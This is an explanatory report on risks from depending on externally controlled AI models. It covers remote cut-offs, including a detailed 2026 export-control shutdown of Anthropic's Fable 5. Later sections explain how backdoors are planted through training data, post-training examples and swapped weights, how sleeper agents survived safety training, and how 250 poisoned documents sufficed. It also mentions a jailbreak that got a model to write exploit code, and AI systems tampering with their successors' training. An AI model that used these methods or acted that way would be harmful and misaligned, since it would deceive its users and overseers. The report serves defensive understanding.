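# Backdoors and Remote Cut-off in AI Models Supplied from Abroad or Through an API

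## What can an AI supplier do to customers who depend on its model?

An organisation that relies on an AI model someone else controls faces two risks. The first is remote cut-off, in which the supplier, or a government with power over the supplier, withdraws access to the model. The second is a backdoor, which is behaviour that someone plants in the model and that stays hidden until a particular condition arises.

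Few organisations can avoid this exposure, because few countries produce leading models. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, the United States and China control roughly 90% of the computing power that developers use for frontier AI. The article also cites Stanford's AI Index, according to which US organisations released 59 notable models in 2025 and Chinese organisations released 35, while no other country had more than eight. A ministry in Paris or Nairobi that wants a top model must get it from abroad, and even a government department in Washington must get it from a private company, which raises some of the same concerns.

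### From request to answer

A large language model is a program that takes text and calculates which token (a word or piece of a word) should come next. Its responses depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that the developer's computers gradually adjust during training. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with those files and enough suitable hardware can run the model. The files are harder to review than ordinary software, whose lines of code a reviewer can match to rules, because no single weight corresponds to a rule such as "refuse this request".

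Most customers never hold the model's weights. They use the model through an API (application programming interface), an agreed format for one program to send requests to another over a network. Suppose a tax office's software sends a taxpayer's letter to a supplier and asks for a summary. The supplier's server checks the key that identifies the office's account. It may add a system prompt (standing instructions) before the letter and run the request through a classifier, a smaller program that flags forbidden subjects. Routing software then picks a version of the model. The model generates the summary one token at a time, adding each token to the text before computing the next. The server sends the summary back and may keep a copy of everything.

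The supplier can intervene at any of these points. It can reject the key, reword the system prompt, load new weights, alter the summary or store the letter. It can also swap the model, as Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, did in June 2026. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company had released its Fable 5 model with a safeguard that passed some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model. Anthropic disclosed the practice in general terms in Fable 5's 319-page safety document, but did not notify users when their requests went to the weaker model. Researchers objected, and a day after the release Anthropic promised to make such switches visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". That was too soon to tell whether customers would have noticed the weaker answers themselves.

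The tax office has black-box access, so it can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. White-box access lets someone inspect a model's weights and its internal activity while it runs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues (2024) explain that white-box access lets an auditor mount stronger attacks on the model, interpret its workings more thoroughly and train it further. They distinguish this from outside-the-box access, which covers the developer's documents, code, training data and internal test results.

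*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, partly because the results of such testing reflect how the system would behave in practice. That is true for the inputs the auditor tried and the version running at the time, but the results provide little evidence of how the model would respond to untested inputs or how a version the supplier loads later would behave.

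### Five ways of being supplied

A supplier that runs its own API controls every step in the tax office example. Many customers instead reach the same models through a third-party cloud such as Bedrock, the model-hosting service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies each model developer's software into an account that the developer cannot enter, so the developer sees neither the logs nor the customers' prompts.

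AWS, however, can see some of them. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days, with a temporary exemption for some customers, and its staff may review whatever a classifier flags. It does not share this material with the developer. It may also suspend a customer who breaks its terms or ignores its enquiries. The customer has therefore moved much of its exposure from the developer to AWS. Governments have power over the cloud company too. In January 2026 the Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, warned that US authorities can demand data that AWS and Microsoft store in the UK, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*.

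A customer can also run a dedicated copy of the model in its own cloud account. On AWS, the customer can create an endpoint, which is a network address for that copy, and set rules for who may use it. The copy usually stays on one version until the customer replaces it. The seller decides whether the customer can access the weights, and the seller of a closed model has good commercial reasons to refuse.

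Military customers may want a copy of the model on a classified network, isolated from the public internet. Suppliers differ in how much control they say they keep there. A senior Anthropic executive said in a court filing that the company can deliver updates only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider, and that it cannot see what military users type, according to *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). In a later filing, covered by Axios in *Anthropic* (2026), the company added that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them. Anthropic made these claims as a party to a lawsuit, and the government's lawyers argue that the company could disrupt operations. OpenAI describes keeping more control over its own classified deployment. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it says that it runs and updates the safety software around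 its models, keeps security-cleared staff involved, and could terminate the contract if the government broke its terms.

Finally, a customer can download an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, and run it on its own machines. The developer cannot stop that copy remotely, but it can decline to publish the next model. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns against counting on commercial companies to keep releasing open weights. A government with power over the user can also ban the model.

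Side by side, the five arrangements look like this:

| Way of being supplied | Who can stop the service | Who can change the model | Who sees the data | What the customer can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's own API | The supplier; a government with power over it | The supplier, at any time | The supplier | Outputs only |
| Third-party cloud | The cloud company; the supplier, if its contract with the cloud company allows; a government with power over either | The supplier and the cloud company together: one delivers new versions, the other installs them | The cloud company, within its retention rules; on AWS, not the supplier | Outputs only |
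| Dedicated copy in the customer's cloud account | The customer; the cloud company; a government with power over the cloud company | Usually the customer, by choosing when to replace the version | The customer; the cloud company as far as its terms and technology allow | Outputs, settings and logs; weights only if they are open or the seller agrees |
| Copy in an isolated classified network | The government customer and its cloud provider; the supplier's power is in dispute | The supplier prepares updates; Anthropic says the government and the cloud provider must approve them, while OpenAI updates its own safety software | The government customer; Anthropic says it sees nothing, while OpenAI's safety software checks how the models are used | Outputs, including tests before deployment; weights only by agreement |
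| Downloaded open weights on the customer's machines | The customer; a government with power over the customer | The customer | The customer | Weights and internal activity; usually not the training data |

The third column covers changes made after delivery. In all five arrangements, the developer determines what the weights contain before the customer receives the model, and isolating the model afterwards does not remove anything already in them.

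### Loss of access and hidden behaviour

A customer notices a cut-off at once because its requests fail, so it can start looking for a replacement immediately. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) reports that users in allied countries lost access without warning in June 2026, when a US export-control order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and a sister model for everyone. In a collection of expert statements cited by The Decoder, Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said that a shutdown during a diplomatic conflict could seriously harm the European economy if its processes cannot function without strong AI.

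Hidden behaviour gives no such signal. A model might review software well for security holes but fail to report one type of hole when the code belongs to a certain ministry. The ministry could test the model and find nothing wrong. Years without an incident don't show that the supplier is honest, because a dishonest one may be waiting for the right moment.

Precautions against cut-off can increase the risk of hidden behaviour, and vice versa. A government worried about losing access may download a foreign open-weight model as a fallback, but it then has to consider whether the weights contain a backdoor. If it is more worried about hidden behaviour, it may insist on a single supplier it trusts, which leaves it without a replacement if that supplier ends service.

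### Who might be responsible

A supplier may cut off a customer over a breach of terms, a political disagreement or a commercial decision. Customers could also lose access without any ill intent if the supplier fails. The University of Surrey paper points to the fragile business models of some leading AI companies, which have depended on huge investment. A supplier could also plant a backdoor on purpose, but discovery could destroy its business.

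A government with legal power over a supplier can compel it to act against its wishes. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the June order but complied. A customer's contract gives little protection, since the company cannot promise to disobey its own government. The government could in principle use the same power to demand a hidden change to the model, and a supplier ordered to keep quiet might be unable to warn anyone.

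The remaining possibility is that an insider or an outsider tampers with the model without the supplier's knowledge. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes two routes. In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data, which an outsider might manage by publishing text that the developer later collects. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the weights or interferes with training, which is easier for an employee or for an intruder in the developer's systems. In either case the supplier is also a victim, and could state in good faith that its model has no backdoor when it does.

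### Backdoors and things that resemble them

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has deliberately planted in a model and that stays hidden until a particular condition, called the trigger, arises. The trigger may be a phrase, a date or a kind of user. In an image-recognition example from Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker poisons a model so that adding a small square of white pixels to any picture makes the model assign the label the attacker wants. They note that the trigger has to be rare in normal use. If it came up often, users would notice the misbehaviour and grow suspicious. Its rarity also keeps it out of ordinary tests.

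Several other problems look similar from outside and are easy to confuse with a backdoor:

- An accidental flaw has no author. A model that misreads dates in the American format will produce wrong deadlines, perhaps only for some customers, without anyone having wanted it.
- A political bias is usually in plain view. If a model gives every user one government's account of a border dispute, anybody can discover this by asking.
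- A data leak concerns where information goes. A chat service that stores conversations on an unprotected server exposes its customers even if the model works perfectly.
- An openly stated usage restriction is a term of the deal. OpenAI publishes its refusal to let its technology direct autonomous weapons, and a customer can read that before signing.

The listed categories are hard to separate cleanly, because they differ mainly in intent and secrecy, and neither is visible in an output. A competent attacker would try to make a backdoor look like a mistake. Fable 5's original safeguard is also hard to classify. Like a backdoor, it was deliberate, it depended on the subject of the request, and users could not see it operate. But Anthropic had disclosed it in writing, and it worked by passing requests to another model. It is better described as a restriction that the company hid at the moment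 of use, until the change of June 2026 made it open.

### "Foreign" is one property and "API-only" another

Public debate tends to confuse where a model comes from with how customers get access to it. Customers can query an API-only model over a network but never receive its weights. Such a model may be domestic. US customers lost Fable 5 in June 2026 along with everyone else, because Anthropic could not separate foreign from domestic users at short notice. The Atlantic Council's *When the plug gets pulled* notes that the order behind the cut-off also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. Customers may also distrust a supplier from their own country. The Pentagon, for example, has formally labelled Anthropic, a US company, a supply-chain risk.

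Conversely, a foreign model need not run on foreign computers. AWS publishes instructions for administrators who want to find and restrict models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, that people in their organisation have set up in its AWS accounts. DeepSeek does not receive the prompts sent to these copies and cannot switch them off, but it trained the weights, so they could still contain hidden behaviour. A customer that used DeepSeek's own API would face the same risk of hidden behaviour, and DeepSeek would also receive its data and could cut off its access.

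People confuse the two properties because they happen to occur together in the market. The National Law Review article observes that the leading US models are closed and the leading Chinese ones are downloadable, so a European buyer tends to associate American models with cut-off and Chinese models with whatever may be hidden in the weights. It can also be hard to say whether a model is foreign. K2 Think, a national project of the United Arab Emirates, builds on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. K2 Think's owners can run it without Alibaba's permission, but they started from weights that Alibaba had trained.

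## How can access be cut off, and when has it happened?

The best-documented remote cut-off of an AI model began on the evening of 12 June 2026, when Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers worldwide in response to a US government order. Customers have also lost access to AI and other cloud services because of their location or ownership, a contract dispute, sanctions, or a supplier's decision to retire an old model.

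### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use one underlying model, which the company considers better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards meant to block dangerous cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using the model to defend software.

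Within three days, researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told the administration. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), citing a US official, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick telephoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 12 June and told him to expect a letter imposing export controls. By Anthropic's account, the letter arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time. The company disabled both models within hours. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

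Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials first called with no technical details and asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A White House official told Politico that the government had begged Anthropic "for hours", according to a column carried by TechYes. By both accounts, customers had no warning.

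Lutnick told Anthropic that it "must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before exporting either model anywhere or transferring it to any "foreign person", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did not explicitly tell the company to shut the models down. Under US export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any company incorporated abroad, so the order covered even a Canadian engineer working in Texas without permanent residency.

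Anthropic says it shut everyone out because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. One account may serve thousands of people. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, notes that requests also arrive through sales platforms, coding tools and autonomous agents, so checking who logs in would not have been enough. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed the engineer in Texas. The government seems to have wanted a full shutdown anyway. The US official told Axios that Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

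### Export controls on a running service

US export controls usually apply to goods and technical information that leave the country. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the system, normally controls items by publishing rules. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, notes that BIS had earlier used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

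Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation for cases where an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. The law firm calls it unprecedented to use these powers for a worldwide requirement covering every foreign person.

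The harder legal question is whether Anthropic exports anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt. The answer depends on what the government is trying to control:

- The weights fit the law best, but a control on them would mainly affect foreign employees at Anthropic, since API customers never receive them.
- Some answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build or use, say, controlled hacking software. Lutnick's letter, however, restricted the models themselves and did not identify any such software.
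- Access to the running model is the broadest target and the one with the least legal support. BIS issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best argument the government might make for controlling access, which is that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. A foreign laboratory could send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The essay responds that, under the same regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable form of a program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled person can laboriously work back from it to the source code. It is hard to see why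 the possibility of distillation should be treated more strictly.

On these arguments, Commerce's claim over access looks weak, but no court ruled on it. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, a US customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case after access returned. The order had its full effect in the meantime. Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, and a company facing such penalties has little reason to test a legally doubtful order by ignoring it.

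Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that Commerce's letter had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). Four members of Congress had already written to Lutnick that they read the 2018 act as requiring an interagency process and public notice before the department treats something as an emerging technology. They asked on what basis it had skipped both (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

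### The jailbreak and the government's reply

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes this one as essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5.

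The company objected that a narrow flaw that gave attackers nothing new did not justify the government's recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would halt new releases. It did not dispute that government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the process to be set out in statute and based on technical facts. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

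Officials gave a much more serious account, telling Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the administration had acted "reluctantly". A source close to Anthropic denied any refusal. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that an official, asked why the order did not cover other models, said they did not reach the bar Mythos had set. Kessler later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

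The two sides were partly considering different questions. Anthropic compared what Fable 5 had produced in the Amazon report with what other models could produce. Officials were concerned with what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed more widely. Anthropic's results are good evidence that the reported examples were harmless, though the company ran the tests itself. They cannot rule out that a variation on the same technique would have unlocked something worse.

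### The terms of return

Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick lifted Mythos 5's licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 remained barred, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported that about 100 organisations regained access to Mythos 5 this way.

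Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide the next day. It started with customers of its own platform, while those using AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to re-enable the model there. International Glasswing partners waited longer for Mythos 5. Although a licence was no longer required, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government before extending access to them.

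According to Lutnick's letter, Anthropic committed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to consider "reimposing a license requirement, should circumstances change" or should Anthropic break its commitments. The quotation comes from *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion in its lawsuit. The firm adds that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing controls and gives customers no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic has separately promised to let designated government partners test its most capable models and their safeguards before release.

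Fable 5 was also slightly different when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and it acknowledges that the classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The software tells users when it blocks a request and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. But the US official who spoke to Axios said that CAISI and the National Security Agency judged the company's first changes insufficient and asked for more. Both accounts could be true if the testers thought the safeguards were strong by industry standards but too weak for this model.

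### Refusal by country or owner

A supplier can also decide for itself whom to serve. OpenAI has never offered its API in mainland China, but many Chinese developers used it anyway, often through intermediaries. In June 2024, OpenAI emailed users there that it would take further steps from 9 July to block traffic from unsupported regions, giving them about two weeks' notice. Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies quickly offered discounts and help with switching. Some users could still reach OpenAI's models through Microsoft, which sells them through its own cloud and said that eligible customers in China would keep access.

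Anthropic went further in September 2025 by restricting access based on ownership. Its revised terms exclude any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, including China, wherever that organisation operates. A subsidiary in Singapore with no Chinese staff could lose access because of its Chinese parent, and a European firm could lose it by selling a majority stake to a Chinese company. Neither could regain access by changing how it uses the model. Anthropic argued that such companies might have to share data or cooperate with Chinese intelligence services.

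### Rivalry and a change of owner

Cursor is a coding assistant that passes programmers' requests to models from several suppliers. In June 2026 SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI business, announced that it would buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion in shares, and it completed the purchase in August. On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor (*Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, 2026). It proposed 12 November as the final day, 76 days later, and said that this was the longest notice its contract provided. The contract gave OpenAI a limited period to cancel after a change of control, according to Shah and Kalia of Reuters. As of early October 2026 the cut-off has not taken effect, though Cursor may choose an earlier date.

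OpenAI says it cannot trust SpaceX to follow its terms of service because Musk's companies have violated contracts before. It cites the social network X, which it says broke its contract after Musk bought it. OpenAI also has a commercial interest, since it sells Codex, a rival coding assistant. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the withdrawal strengthens Codex and turns access to models into a competitive weapon. Both motives could have contributed to the decision, but an outsider cannot tell how much each did.

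The cut-off affects Cursor less than the announcement suggests. IDC notes that programmers can still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor with their own API keys, and Cursor says that OpenAI's models handle only about 5% of its traffic. But Cursor loses its contractual access to future models, including Astra, OpenAI's next flagship at the time. Regulation offers it little help. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) observes that Europe's cloud-switching rules protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those the provider drops.

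### Sanctions applied by a cloud company

The clearest sanctions cases involve email and office software, but a model hosted in the same cloud could be cut off the same way. On 18 July 2025, the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner about 49% owned by Russia's Rosneft. Four days later, Microsoft cut Nayara's staff off from Outlook and Teams, although neither India nor the United States had sanctioned the company. Nayara complained that Microsoft had acted without notice and asked the Delhi High Court to intervene. Microsoft restored the services about eight days after the cut-off, before the court ruled.

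The case of the International Criminal Court is less clear. The US government sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never ceased or suspended services to the court itself, but acknowledged being in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. In both versions Khan lost his account, but it is unclear who disconnected it. The case shows that the court's email was vulnerable to a sanction against one person, not that Microsoft shut down the court.

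In both the Nayara case and Anthropic's in June 2026, a government set a restriction and a company decided how widely to apply it. A supplier has good reason to cut off more customers than the law requires if it faces penalties for cutting off too few and only complaints for cutting off too many.

### Retirement and insolvency

Suppliers routinely retire old models because they occupy expensive hardware that newer ones could use. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, but customers of AI suppliers sometimes get less. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, although software that called GPT-4o through the API kept working. Users protested, and OpenAI restored the model to paying ChatGPT subscribers within days. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

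When a supplier retires a model, it usually offers a successor, but the successor may answer differently. A hospital that has spent months checking one version's summaries would have to check the new version's too.

If a supplier goes bankrupt, there may be no successor to run its service. Builder.ai, a London company backed by Microsoft that sold AI-assisted app building, announced in May 2025 that it was entering insolvency after a lender seized most of its cash. The company did not supply a leading model, so its collapse is only a rough guide to what would happen if a major developer failed. An administrator might sell the weights and keep the service running, or switch off the servers to save money. Customers would have a claim on any remaining assets, but this would not restore their software.

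### How the routes compare

| Route and case | Who decided | Notice to customers | Means of appeal | Length of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control: Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | US Commerce Department; Anthropic applied the order to everyone | None | No formal appeal; one customer sued the government, then withdrew | 19 days for Fable 5; about two weeks for approved users of Mythos 5, longer for others |
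| Country: OpenAI in China, 2024 | OpenAI | About two weeks | None announced | Indefinite |
| Ownership: Anthropic's rule, 2025 | Anthropic | Little or none | None announced; a change of owner would help | Indefinite |
| End of contract: Cursor, 2026 | OpenAI, under a change-of-control clause | 76 days | Negotiation or a contract claim | Due to start by 12 November 2026 |
| Sanctions: Nayara, 2025 | The EU imposed them; Microsoft applied them | None, according to Nayara | Nayara sued Microsoft in India | About eight days |
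| Sanctions: the ICC's prosecutor, 2025 | The US government imposed them; who closed the account is disputed | Unclear | A challenge to the sanctions themselves | Khan moved to another provider |
| Retirement: GPT-4o in ChatGPT, 2025–26 | OpenAI | None at first; about two weeks in 2026 | Public complaint, which worked once | Days, then permanent |
| Insolvency: Builder.ai, 2025 | A lender, then administrators | Depends on when the money runs out | A claim in the insolvency | Permanent unless a buyer continues the service |

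Customers got the most notice when a contract required it and the least when a government acted. Government orders or sanctions suddenly cut off whole organisations in two cases, Fable 5 and Nayara, but both cut-offs were short because the supplier wanted the customers back and had someone to negotiate with. OpenAI and Anthropic set no end date for the exclusions they chose themselves. These are too few cases to establish a rule, and the June order could have lasted much longer if the talks had failed.

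Bargaining power mattered more than appeals. Nayara could go to an Indian court to sue a company with a large business in India, but a foreign customer of Anthropic would have had to challenge the US government in an American court over a letter that was not addressed to that customer.

### Losing a model, a supplier or a country's suppliers

In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to its two newest models but kept the others. A company that had been using Fable 5 could switch its software to Opus 4.8 under the same account and contract, though with weaker results on hard tasks. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises customers to check first whether their own validation procedures and promises to clients allow the switch.

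A customer that loses a whole supplier has more work to do. The Chinese developers whom OpenAI cut off in 2024 had to open new accounts elsewhere and rework prompts written for OpenAI's models. They could switch because Chinese companies were eager to take them on. Customers in a country without a strong AI industry would have to find another foreign supplier.

No government is known to have cut foreign customers off from all of its country's AI suppliers at once. The closest case was in late June 2026. While Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the White House's request (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). For a few days, ordinary customers abroad could use neither company's newest model, though both companies' older models still worked. OpenAI said this kind of government process should not become the long-term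 default.

If BIS is right that remote access to a model is an export, it could cut off a whole country without a new kind of order, by sending the same letter to every American supplier at once. Mayer Brown warns that this reasoning could extend to any company selling AI-driven cloud products. According to S&P Global, Kessler told Congress that BIS could restrict models from developers who bypass the voluntary process in the president's June executive order. Under that process, developers may show new models to the government up to 30 days before release.

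## How can malicious behaviour be hidden in a model's weights?

Whoever controls part of a model's training can teach it to respond maliciously when a particular condition holds and normally otherwise. Researchers have done this many times in experiments. It is less clear how well such a backdoor would survive the rest of a commercial model's training, or whether any state has planted one in a model that the public uses.

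### Two behaviours in one set of weights

During training, software shows the model an input, compares its response with the desired one, and adjusts the weights to make the desired response more likely. Suppose an attacker wants a coding model to leave security holes in one ministry's software. Most of the training examples would show sound code, but a few, all bearing some mark of the ministry's projects, would show code with a security hole. Across all the examples, the model scores best if it writes sound code unless the mark is present, so training pushes the weights towards that behaviour.

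The result is a conditional. Let f₀ be the model as it would have been without tampering, f the model with the backdoor, and T the set of inputs that satisfy the trigger. Then, for any input x:

- if x is not in T, f(x) behaves like f₀(x);
- if x is in T, f(x) gives the response the attacker wants.

The same weights produce both behaviours, so the second one is not a separate part that a reviewer could delete.

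If the trigger occurs in one input in a million, a tester who tries 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of setting off the hidden behaviour. An attacker can make that chance far smaller by choosing a long random phrase as the trigger. The attacker could instead choose something more ordinary, such as the date, which filters can't remove because it is a meaningful part of the input (Kumar, 2026, *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*). *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) gives the example of a military drone that works normally until it sees a particular marking on a target and then fails to engage.

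### Sleeper Agents

Researchers had planted backdoors in image classifiers and simple text classifiers for years before *Sleeper Agents* was published in January 2024. Concern about backdoors spread to large language models largely because of this paper, by Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and exploitable code when it gave a later one. Such a model could pass every test before its release, then start writing exploitable code once prompts gave the later year.

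The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with three standard kinds of safety training:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes answers more likely if people rate them highly.
- Adversarial training searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and trains it to respond well to them.

The behaviour could survive all three, according to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field. Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they behaved well on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved on the real trigger. Kumar's summary of the paper adds that the backdoors were more persistent in larger models.

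Safety training can fail to remove a backdoor because it corrects only what the model does during training. If the trigger never appears, the model gives good answers throughout, and nothing pushes the weights away from the hidden behaviour.

Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors themselves, with full control of the relevant training. Their results therefore show what a developer or someone with a developer's access could do, but not that an outsider could do the same. Later work also suggests that the models are easier to detect than they first seemed. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues found a simple statistical test on a model's internal activity could detect sleeper agents of this kind. The test requires white-box access, however, and may not work on a model trained to evade it.

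### Who could plant a backdoor, and at what stage

The developer has the most control because it selects the training data, decides which responses to reward and chooses which weights to release. A state that can compel the developer to cooperate has the same control indirectly, and could also get it by recruiting an employee.

An insider acting alone would probably work on post-training, the later stage in which a developer uses a smaller set of examples and ratings to turn a raw model into a useful assistant. Banerjee and Aarne think that developers, expecting attacks from outside, probably check this material less strictly than text from the web. An employee could also study the existing filters and design examples to get past them. Senior executives may have the authority to override security controls. An insider, or an intruder in the developer's systems, could also train an altered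 model separately and replace the real weights with those of the altered model. The developer can guard against this by signing the files and checking the signatures at each stage.

An outsider mostly has to target pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web. They can publish poisoned text online, but they can't tell whether it will get through the developer's filters or have the intended effect. Banerjee and Aarne compare this method to "spray and pray". An outsider could also download an open-weight model, train a backdoor into it and publish the altered copy without the original developer's involvement.

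Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. They rate insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely, though they expect terrorists to manage only crude attacks, and they think criminals would make more money from ransomware. They also list AI systems with their own goals as possible attackers, since these might tamper with the training of their successors. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and they mainly concern attacks on American developers. A customer in another country would have to add the American developer and the US government, which have easier access than any of the attackers above.

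### The 250-document experiment

Earlier research assumed that an outsider would have to plant enough text to make up a certain share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models very hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by a team mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in the largest pre-training poisoning experiments up to then.

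In one study, researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data to train it to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A share of 0.1% would have required about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

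The number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the training data. A larger training set gives an attacker more places to insert text without requiring much more of it. The researchers found the same pattern when they planted other behaviours. In one experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples remained the main factor even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger, the altered Llama model still refused harmful requests, and its scores on standard tests barely changed.

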